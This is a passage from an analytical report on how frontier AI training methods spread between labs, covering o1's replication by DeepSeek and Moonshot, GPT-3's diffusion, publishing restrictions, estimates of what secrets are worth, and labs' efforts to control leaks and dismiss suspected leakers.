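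*Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that DeepSeek found RL alone was enough for a model to learn to check its own answers, whereas Moonshot fine-tuned its model on long chains of thought before RL. Moonshot also ordered its problems by difficulty and gradually lengthened the chains it permitted, according to the RLHF Book lecture. If the two companies had worked from the same leaked recipe, these details would probably have been more alike. Both, however, took the direction that OpenAI's staff had talked about and left out the same complicated parts.

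### Did they copy o1's outputs?

If the followers relied on distillation, the hints hardly mattered. The 2024 AIME scores below help show how well a model could do through imitation.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Per cent correct | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No special training | 9.3 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| o1 | OpenAI's undisclosed RL method | 74.4 or 79.2 | *KIMI K1.5*; *DeepSeek-R1* |
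| Shanghai group's 72B model | Distillation from o1-mini | 43 | Huang and colleagues |
| Kimi k1.5 | Fine-tuning on long chains of thought, then RL | 77.5 | *KIMI K1.5* |
| R1-Zero | RL alone, on a 671B model | 77.9 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1 | Fine-tuning on some examples, then RL | 79.8 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL alone, on a 32B model | 47.0 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
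| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | RL alone, on a 7B model older than o1 | 22.3 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The two figures for o1 come from different tests of the model, and OpenAI's 83 per cent probably pools many attempts at each problem, so differences of a few points mean little.

The Shanghai model fell well short of its teacher. It solved 13 problems where o1-mini solved 21, and R1 and k1.5 both scored above o1-mini. DeepSeek's own distillation worked much better. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, against 47.0 for a model of the same size trained with RL alone. R1 shows its complete chain of thought, and DeepSeek used it to generate 800,000 samples. The Shanghai group's shortfall may come partly from working with reconstructed reasoning. If so, hiding the chain of thought protected OpenAI, at least for a while, but the experiments differ in too many other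 ways to be sure.

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against distillation as the main explanation for DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek says the model had no fine-tuning examples to imitate and that its reward depended only on the answer and the format. This argument doesn't apply to k1.5, or fully to R1, because training for both began with fine-tuning on written chains of thought, which can come from another company's model.

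DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge a less direct route. They trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and say they deliberately added no synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They accept that V3 may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly, and that exposure to reasoning in its training text helped it propose plausible solutions for RL to select from. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from this kind of RL, so the method worked partly because the base model could already solve 15.6 per cent of AIME problems. OpenAI's outputs on the web could have contributed to that ability.

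To test this, the researchers applied the same RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have seen o1's reasoning. The fine-tuned version scored 7.9 per cent, and the version trained with RL scored 22.3. On the 2025 competition, held after the model's release, they scored 4.6 and 18.1. This shows that the method works without help from o1. But 22.3 per cent is far below R1-Zero's 77.9, and the test can't show that R1-Zero would have done as well on a cleaner base. Qwen2-Math-7B's training data could also have included GPT-4 outputs, which had been on the web since 2023.

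### Did DeepSeek find it independently?

DeepSeek had worked on RL for reasoning before R1. According to the R1 report, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, the company's earlier work had depended heavily on supervised data, which was slow to gather, so the team tested whether a model could learn to reason without any. DeepSeek's staff had also developed the algorithm that compares attempts with one another and described it in an earlier paper. None of this required a hint from OpenAI. For tree search, the researchers name as their inspiration AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind had published years before.

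The decisive experiments are hard to date. The researchers describe tests on Qwen2-Math-7B, and their phrase "prior to the launch" of o1 could refer either to the tests or to Alibaba's release of the model. The second reading fits better with their stated purpose, which was to make sure that the model had not seen any o1-style reasoning. If the tests came before the launch, DeepSeek had plain RL working on a small model before OpenAI announced anything, which would come close to proving independent discovery. If the phrase refers only to the model's release, the tests could have happened at any time, including after R1 came out. At least some of the testing took place after o1's launch, because the scores on the 2025 competition must date from 2025.

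DeepSeek's first substantial gains came with larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 230-billion-parameter model of DeepSeek's own. The Qwen was apparently from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba released in September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview. If the Qwen was the first to show the gains, DeepSeek's breakthrough came after o1-preview. But DeepSeek's own model was several months older than the Qwen, so the first gains could also have come before o1-preview.

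The full-size run for R1-Zero started from the pretrained version of V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, so the run probably began after the podcast and the forum talk. If so, DeepSeek already knew what OpenAI had achieved, and roughly how, when it decided on its largest expenditure, whatever it had found earlier with smaller models.

### Hints or existence proof?

Knowing that o1's results were possible would explain why DeepSeek persisted with plain RL after its first two models had failed to improve. But tree search and process reward models had failed too, and o1's scores alone gave no reason to prefer plain RL over a better-built search.

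Brown's comment that a simple baseline produced backtracking, and El-Kishky's that the exploring happens in the text, both gave followers a reason to continue with the simple method. But OpenAI's announcement had already named RL, printed complete chains of thought and shown two charts on compute. Readers could see in those chains that the model explored and corrected itself in one continuous text. In conversation, OpenAI's researchers mostly added an account of how the behaviour had appeared and the news that specialised systems had done worse. This could have spared a follower some weeks of doubt, but it is less likely to have supplied the idea for the method.

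DeepSeek's failures with tree search and process rewards also limit how much influence the hints could have had. If the company tried these methods after September 2024, it did so despite remarks that pointed the other way. If it tried them earlier, it had no public remarks about o1 to go by. In both cases, the paper attributes the decision to abandon them to poor experimental results. The remarks might have made the team quicker to accept those results, but nothing in the paper's account of the failures suggests so.

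The timing suggests that rumours of a reasoning model helped OpenAI's rivals much less than o1-preview, a model that anyone could test. Ten months passed between the first Q* rumours and o1-preview, and no rival released a comparable model in that time. DeepSeek's researchers call o1 the first reasoning model. Two followers matched the full o1's scores about four months after the preview came out. Buck Shlegeris also reported second-hand that OpenAI's staff overestimated how much their rivals knew about the chain-of-thought training. The rumours may still have helped, because a company that began work on reasoning in November 2023 because of Q* would have been well prepared when o1 appeared, and its progress would now look very fast.

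DeepSeek and Moonshot released their papers on the same day, but this does not show that they reached their results at the same time. In *Emergency Pod*, recorded that week, Nathan Labenz noted that Moonshot's paper came out a few hours after DeepSeek's. This reminded him of OpenAI and Google racing to pre-empt each other's launches, though he did not know whether that was happening in China. A company may hold back a finished model or hurry out an unfinished one when a rival is about to publish, so the releases show only that both companies had succeeded by January 2025.

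Timing can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the existence proof, because OpenAI announced the scores, named RL as the method and sent its researchers out to talk within about three weeks. Separating them would require a capable developer that had seen the scores but heard nothing about the method, and there was none. Independent discovery is easier to test, because a dated record of DeepSeek's first successful run with plain RL would show whether it came before OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024.

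## How much does informal disclosure matter compared with published papers?

When DeepSeek and Moonshot set out to match o1, they could draw on OpenAI's announcement, recorded talks and a product that anyone could test. Labs trying to match a competitor usually have several such sources at once and seldom record how much each one helped. But the sources differ in what information they can convey, whom they reach and how early, and these differences give some idea of where informal disclosure could matter more than a paper.

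### What each channel can carry

The table rates six channels on the five levels of content. The ratings are rough judgements, and the row for gossip is the least certain because hardly anyone records private conversations.

| Channel | That it works | Which direction | What failed | At what scale | Implementation detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from frontier labs | Yes, often late | Yes, if the company allows it | Seldom | Usual until 2022, now rare | Much until 2022, now little |
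| Open-weight release with a technical report | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Much, but not the data |
| Talks, podcasts and posts | Yes | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, in rough terms | Almost never |
| Private gossip | Yes, sometimes before release | Probably often | Probably | Sometimes | Only what fits in a conversation |
| Staff moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tacit knowledge |
| Distillation | No, the product has already shown it | No | No | No | No, but it passes on some of the model's skills |

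A paper reaches everybody at once, but the company decides what goes into it and when it appears. An open-weight release reaches nearly as many people and lets the developer hide less, because anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters, see how the layers fit together and run their own tests. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe.

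Someone who changes jobs takes all five levels of content with them, but only to one company at a time. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, described this route in April 2026 in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She says that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences and that researchers frequently carry such secrets between companies and countries in their heads, but she gives no example.

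Job changes also bring know-how to leading developers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but Epoch AI points out that others go the opposite way and that richer companies can outbid poorer ones. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

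Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's answers without learning the methods behind it, and it doesn't take very many answers. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. According to Toner, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation fully explains how followers get models to reason well in many different settings, since that usually takes large-scale RL of their own. A company that distils heavily could therefore still benefit from a hint about how to run its RL.

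Private disclosure has a clear advantage over the other channels because it can start earlier. Outsiders can't distil a model until customers have access to it, and the lab's paper, if there is one, normally comes later still. A friend or a new colleague can describe a method while the model is still in training. The value of this head start depends on how long the lab holds the model back. According to Buck Shlegeris, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. He thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models much sooner after finishing them.

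### How GPT-3 spread

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Two years later Ben Cottier studied how other developers came to have similar models, using public documents and conversations with about 30 experts. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his findings.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but said nothing publicly about it for another year. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 as closely as it could and released OPT-175B, which was about as good, in May 2022.

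OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture, training process and numerical settings, but not its training code, dataset or weights. The time Meta needed therefore shows how slowly even a well-described method can spread. Cottier thought the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by finding people with experience of large training runs. He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million. Much of the saving came from better chips, but he said newly published insights and open-source software also made the job easier.

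Of three things that sped followers up, Cottier ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do first, free compute from sponsors second, and open-source tools for large training runs third. He noticed that excitement rose sharply later, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter, so the publicity didn't come mainly from the paper. These users had no inside knowledge, but their posts spread the news that such a model was possible, much as a researcher's remark would.

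The table gives his best guesses at what particular pieces of information were worth.

| What followers had or lacked | Developer | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | 6 months gained | 1–18 months |
| GPT-3's published settings | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | 1 month gained | 0–3 months |
| No open-source training code | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
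| No open-source training code | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| No large public dataset, or code to make one | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but Cottier thought they had lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them bigger improved them so predictably. This insight had the largest effect, and it was also the easiest information to say aloud. The published settings mattered much less. Cottier estimated that having all of them saves about 8 per cent of the compute cost of a replication, or roughly half a million dollars for a project the size of Meta's.

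The value of implementation detail also depended on the follower. EleutherAI, which had few people and relied on donated compute, lost about four times as much time to missing code as Meta did. A weak follower needs the detail, which papers and released code supply and conversation mostly can't, while a strong follower may need only one sentence about what works.

Cottier could not tell whether that sentence reached DeepMind and Google through inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement afterwards. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind may therefore have needed less persuading than the six-month estimate suggests. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they didn't seem to have mattered so far, although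 he suspected that information sometimes leaked between peers at different labs. So his ranking can't show that gossip mattered less than papers. He also warned that much of his data was very uncertain and that he was generalising from a few models of one kind.

The Chinchilla results allow a rough comparison between private knowledge and a published paper. Cottier estimated that they cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third. If people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, as Shlegeris says, at least three companies knew how to make this saving before DeepMind published. Yet most of the models in Cottier's study still followed the older, less efficient rule, so any informal reports of the better one had either not reached most developers or not convinced them. Some of those teams, such as Meta's, were deliberately copying GPT-3's proportions, which weakens this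 evidence. Once DeepMind published, any developer could read the rule and the experiments behind it.

### The retreat from publishing

Every developer in Cottier's case studies published its training process, architecture and settings. In his companion post, *Publication decisions for large language models*, he found that researchers at the leading companies still had strong incentives to publish. But he estimated that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine, partly to slow the spread of a powerful model. He saw a 70 per cent chance that the top three developers would become more closed.

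He was proved right about OpenAI within months, when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing even its size. In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances and that universities contributed surprisingly little to progress at the frontier. He thought people underrated secrets because, until a couple of years earlier, developers had been able to read nearly everything.

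Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its rules. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that article, mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement that researchers get several approvals. The embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their accounts are good evidence that the rules exist, but the people who talk to a reporter may be those who most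 dislike the rules.

Six months is a long embargo in this field. If a follower typically trails the frontier by about four months, it will often have developed a capability itself before the paper on it comes out. The paper may still explain why the method works or save later followers some money, but it can't speed up the closest rivals much. The Chinese researchers who told Kevin Xu that they no longer looked for ideas at conferences had noticed this too.

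The most detailed public accounts of how to build a strong model now tend to come from developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. DeepSeek's report on R1 covers all five levels of content, including failed experiments, and no talk or podcast about o1 came close to that. Shlegeris says outsiders can learn about many of the aspects of training they might care about, including RL, from open-weight models.

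American labs can read these reports too. Epoch AI mentions two of DeepSeek's published inventions: MLA, a memory-saving form of attention, and GRPO, the RL algorithm behind R1. A frontier lab can adopt either one for free and run it on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

This source may be shrinking as well. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes growing delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 the day it announced the model but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and it has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. RedMonk thinks the reasons for delay have shifted from safety reviews to business. A company can keep writing technical reports while it restricts its weights, but both decisions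 depend on the same commercial judgement.

As closed labs publish less, a larger share of what outsiders learn about their methods comes from talks, gossip and former staff. This share would rise even if researchers said exactly as much informally in 2026 as they did in 2020, so the rise doesn't mean that more is leaking.

### What are the secrets worth?

Several people have tried to estimate the value of what the labs know, and they were measuring different things.

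| Source | Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 10 to 100 times more compute | Advances that American labs would build up over several years if none leaked | Extrapolation from past progress |
| Mertens and colleagues | 7.5 times more compute | Progress that developers shared between early 2023 and late 2024 | Regression on 809 models |
| Epoch AI | Less than 10 times more compute | How far copying rivals' innovations can make up for a shortage of chips | Case studies and judgement |
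| Shlegeris | 2.5 months | An employee's knowledge compared with that of a well-connected outsider | Judgement, similar to the median view of staff he asked |

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, if American labs kept all their methods secret, a rival without them would need ten times as many chips to keep up after two years and a hundred times as many after four. He compared this with export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold.

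The calculation assumes that nothing gets out. Mertens and colleagues found that the progress common to all developers was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, which also comes to a little over threefold a year. So improvements of about the size that Aschenbrenner hoped to protect seem to have become common to all developers within the period, although most frontier labs had stopped publishing. The match is only rough, because their figure comes from one test, MMLU-Pro, and his from a broader trend. Their regression also does not show how the progress became common. Developers could have read the same papers, hired each other's staff, distilled the same models or had the same idea.

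Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference by being more efficient. Copying the leader's methods would close the gap only if it helped the follower more than the leader. A trick that both sides use leaves a tenfold gap as it was, and leaders copy followers too. Epoch AI also cites economic research finding that when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. It doubts that benefits of this kind could replace 90 per cent of a developer's chips. It thinks distillation could help more, perhaps reducing the compute needed severalfold, and allows that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn its argument.

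Epoch AI adds in a note that companies also benefit from being near their rivals, and that this probably helps the rich labs clustered around San Francisco most. If so, private gossip may help the leading labs keep up with one another more than it helps distant labs catch up. The same essay repeats a rumour, which Epoch AI heard by word of mouth and found plausible, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, Anthropic had either done most of the work already or needed little more than the announcement. Gossip before the announcement could have helped in either case, but the rumour doesn't show whether it did.

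Shlegeris compared a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that showed him everything he would learn anyway over the next few months. He asked how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see to be as valuable as the job, and his median guess was 2.5 months. He was judging what helps make AI safe, and he considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. A competitor trying to copy a model would care far more about algorithms, so inside information could be worth more to a competitor than to him.

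Shlegeris also already hears a good deal of gossip, so his figure leaves out what he has learned from it. A researcher with no friends at the labs would be further behind. The difference between their lags would be one measure of informal disclosure, but nobody appears to have estimated it.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, 2.5 months of better algorithms would be equivalent to only about 27 per cent more compute, far less than his factor of ten to a hundred. But he and Shlegeris may disagree less than these figures suggest, because Aschenbrenner was estimating what secrets would be worth if labs kept them for years, and Shlegeris what one lab's secrets are worth while ideas keep getting out. If a lab's advantage is small today, that could mean that there isn't much to know, as Shlegeris believes, or that outsiders soon learn most of what there is.

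### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how quickly followers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

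Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the closed leader by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and identified the latest date on which the closed leader was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

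Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and had an estimated score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind under the strict rule. But the margins of error overlap widely, so the generous rule could treat the two as level.

The lag also depends on the skill. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber security, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla used METR's measurements to calculate a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. Public tests probably understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to published questions. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public and private tests, suggests that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two.

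No single channel explains any of these figures. The lag results from the follower's own research, its compute, the papers and reports it reads, its distillation, the people it hires and whatever its staff hear. Toner lists several of these routes, along with theft, to warn senators against concentrating on distillation, which she thinks is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its models. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Toner also stresses that Chinese scientists are innovative. She relied on public information and says that even distillation's contribution is unclear.

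Model release dates are also a poor guide to when companies acquire a method. If Anthropic did reproduce o1's approach in two weeks, it still waited until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview, to release its first reasoning model. Frontier labs also hold back finished models, sometimes for safety or commercial reasons, so a follower that looks three months behind the leader's public models may be further behind its private ones.

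A short lag does give some evidence of when followers start. If a new training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a company that trails by 93 days can hardly have waited for its rival's release, worked out the method and then trained a model from scratch. It must have begun earlier or built on a model it already had. A tip from inside the leading lab could explain an early start, but so could independent work in the same direction or a public remark about where the labs were heading, such as Dan Roberts's talk about spending more compute on RL.

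Amazon's position in Raschka's comparison also suggests that being close to the people who know the secrets isn't enough. Amazon is an American company with enormous computing resources, and it can hire from the frontier labs without anyone moving abroad. Yet its model, Ergo, was nearly twice as far behind as the one from Moonshot, a much smaller company in Beijing. Ergo may not have been the best model Amazon could make, and a single comparison is weak evidence.

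Followers caught up faster with o1, whose method OpenAI concealed, than with GPT-3, whose architecture and settings it published. An open-weight model as good as GPT-3 took 23 months to appear, while DeepSeek released one as strong as o1 about four months after the preview. This suggests that neither leaks nor papers mattered most to how quickly followers caught up. Cottier found that a lack of compute, expertise and conviction held developers back in 2020. By late 2024, far more companies had the chips and experienced staff, and nearly all of them had already decided that catching up was worth the money. The best followers had enough of all three to work from the little that OpenAI had said about o1.

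## Can labs stop their researchers from talking, and do they try?

OpenAI was able to reveal little about o1 partly because it had limited who could discuss the project in its offices. Labs also coach researchers before interviews, search staff messages for leaks and dismiss people they accuse of leaking. These measures work better on documents and public statements than on remarks at parties. The known cases suggest labs mostly punish disclosures that leave a record.

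### Limiting who knows

Compartmentalisation means giving each project's details only to the staff who need them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays the report and says that the changes sped up after DeepSeek released its reasoning model that January.

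Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* gives more detail from the same newspaper. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, under a practice the company called "information tenting".

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 26 per cent if 30 people know and 95 per cent if 300 do. Training that halved each person's chance would still leave the group of 300 with a 78 per cent risk, so the lab would do better to reduce the group to 30.

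Limiting information to small groups makes the work harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and Maginative says OpenAI has since refined the policy. OpenAI may also have loosened it or applied it to only a few projects, since strict limits are hard to reconcile with the 2026 reports of how much anybody with access to its code could see.

If Shlegeris's hearsay about how little OpenAI's rivals knew is right, the o1 tent held, even though the project's code names got out.

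### What staff may say in public

The large labs do not appear to publish their rules on talks, podcasts and social media posts. OpenAI has advertised for a *Research Communications Manager* to prepare researchers and executives for interviews and public appearances, and to help "define and reinforce" the company's point of view on topics such as reasoning. A researcher who goes on a podcast after that preparation has probably agreed beforehand which subjects to avoid. The advertisement doesn't cover what happens when somebody accepts an invitation without telling the communications team.

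OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith about workplace conduct, business practices or the safety of its technology. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Anthropic had already taken similar steps. Neither company's policy gives researchers permission to discuss training methods at a conference.

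OpenAI used to threaten departing employees' equity to keep them quiet. In 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements they had to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a Pixel Envy blog post on that reporting, explains that the company told people who refused that it could cancel their equity, and then that it could stop them from selling it. Most signed. After the story came out, OpenAI said it was changing its documents and releasing former staff from some of these obligations. The agreements caused a scandal largely because they covered criticism of the company as well as its secrets, but they show that threatening people's shares can keep most of them quiet.

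### Aschenbrenner and the leak hunts

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. The Information broke the story, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, but could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked. Izmailov had worked on reasoning, so he may have known something about the methods behind o1, which OpenAI released five months later.

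Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June on Patel's podcast, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He says this was normal at the time and that he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for his team's work.

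He believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was a memo in which he called its security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and algorithmic secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says that when the company fired him, it told him the memo was why it was not just giving him another warning.

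OpenAI says it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information, according to Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. A spokesperson said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Aschenbrenner's account of the motive conflicts with OpenAI's, and outsiders know the document only from his description. He also had a reason to present himself as punished for warning about security, since he published *Situational Awareness* the same month he gave his account.

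Several researchers also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had revealed OpenAI's GPU count at a holiday party to Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Two of them said they had overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny the exchange, and Aschenbrenner's dismissal was unrelated to it. If the witnesses are right, he faced no known consequence for giving the number to another company's chief executive, while a document he had checked for secrets contributed to his dismissal.

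Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI found the document by going through all his digital records, more than six months after he had shared it from his work account. By then he had forgotten who had received it. The company could not have searched a conversation at a party in the same way.

By 2026 OpenAI was reportedly automating part of its search for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* relays a report in The Information based on one unnamed source. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The program looks for files and channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has caught anybody.

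Such a tool works better when fewer people can open each file. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, describes a company of 3,000 people who constantly discuss their work on Slack. Suppose an article draws on a file that 400 of them could open, which is too many suspects. If the same person leaks from another file, which a different set of 400 could open, only about 54 people are likely to have had access to both. A third such leak would cut the list to about 8. Colleagues on one team tend to have access to the same files, so a real list would shrink more slowly, and it would not shrink at all if everyone could open everything. The tents would therefore help the company identify leakers as well as limit who can leak.

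The method requires a published text, such as a journalist's article, that the security team can compare with its files. If someone at a rival lab hears a hint at dinner and the lab changes the order of its experiments, there is no such text.

### Departures from xAI and Thinking Machines

Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on human data at Elon Musk's company xAI, resigned in February 2025 over a social media post ranking AI models by how well they write code. He had placed "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)", xAI's forthcoming model, below several of OpenAI's. According to his account, quoted in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025), xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because the post confirmed Grok 3's existence. Musk and the company had already announced the model.

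De Kraker suspected that the low ranking had annoyed his employer. Musk replied only "That's weird", so the public has only De Kraker's account. Press accounts are also unclear about how he left. Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk's AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting* describes a forced resignation, despite its headline. In the same post De Kraker mentioned a "very cool" feature he had been working on but declined to describe it, because that really would be confidential.

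Sulaiman Ghori, an xAI engineer, left the company in January 2026, days after appearing on the podcast Relentless. International Business Times UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* summarises what he disclosed. He said that xAI had built its data centres on short-term leases because this was the fastest way to get permits, and compared the arrangement to the paperwork for a travelling carnival. He also said that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's core production APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests and data. Colleagues had sometimes asked him why a member of his team was absent, and he had then found that the "employee" was an AI.

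None of this would help a competitor train a model. The remark about agents is at most evidence that one engineer can supervise that many on a large job. The remarks about permits were more awkward for xAI, which was already facing complaints that it ran gas turbines at its Memphis site without the right permits.

Despite the article's headline, it is speculation that Ghori lost his job because of the podcast. Neither he nor xAI has given a reason. In *xAI Engineer Fired for Podcasting?*, an episode of a San Francisco podcast recorded that week, Jayden asks whether Ghori gave away secrets or simply failed to get approval from the communications staff, and admits to not knowing. The timing is suggestive, because Ghori had been praising the company and recruiting only days earlier. But many others were leaving too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI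 company* that by 11 February xAI had lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks.

On 14 January 2026 Mira Murati, the former OpenAI executive who runs Thinking Machines Lab, announced that Barret Zoph, her cofounder and chief technology officer, had left. About an hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired him and two of his colleagues, all former OpenAI employees. Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to another publication's reporting cited by Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. One person familiar with the company told Wired that Zoph had been accused of sharing confidential information with competitors, according to Finviz's *Barret Zoph reportedly fired from Thinking Machines by Mira Murati* (2026).

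That accusation rests on one unnamed source, who did not say what the information was. OpenAI told its employees that it did not share Murati's concerns, but it had just hired Zoph. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* retells a different explanation from The Wall Street Journal, that Murati was unhappy with Zoph's work and with his relationship with a junior colleague. Zoph says Murati's company fired him only after it learned that he was leaving, and never cited his performance or any unethical conduct to him. He calls any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

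OpenAI said its talks with the three had been going on for weeks. Anyone negotiating a move to a competitor has to discuss what he can do, so even an honest candidate may find it hard to separate his own expertise from his employer's secrets, but that difficulty doesn't show that the accusation is true.

No public evidence shows that a training method reached a competitor in any of these cases. The same is true of Mikita Balesni, who like Aschenbrenner says he had removed the secrets from the document he shared, and of the two colleagues OpenAI fired with him. The labs may have evidence they haven't released. Without it, these dismissals show how far a company will go to control information, but not that they prevented a rival from learning anything useful.

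### Why a hint is hard to police

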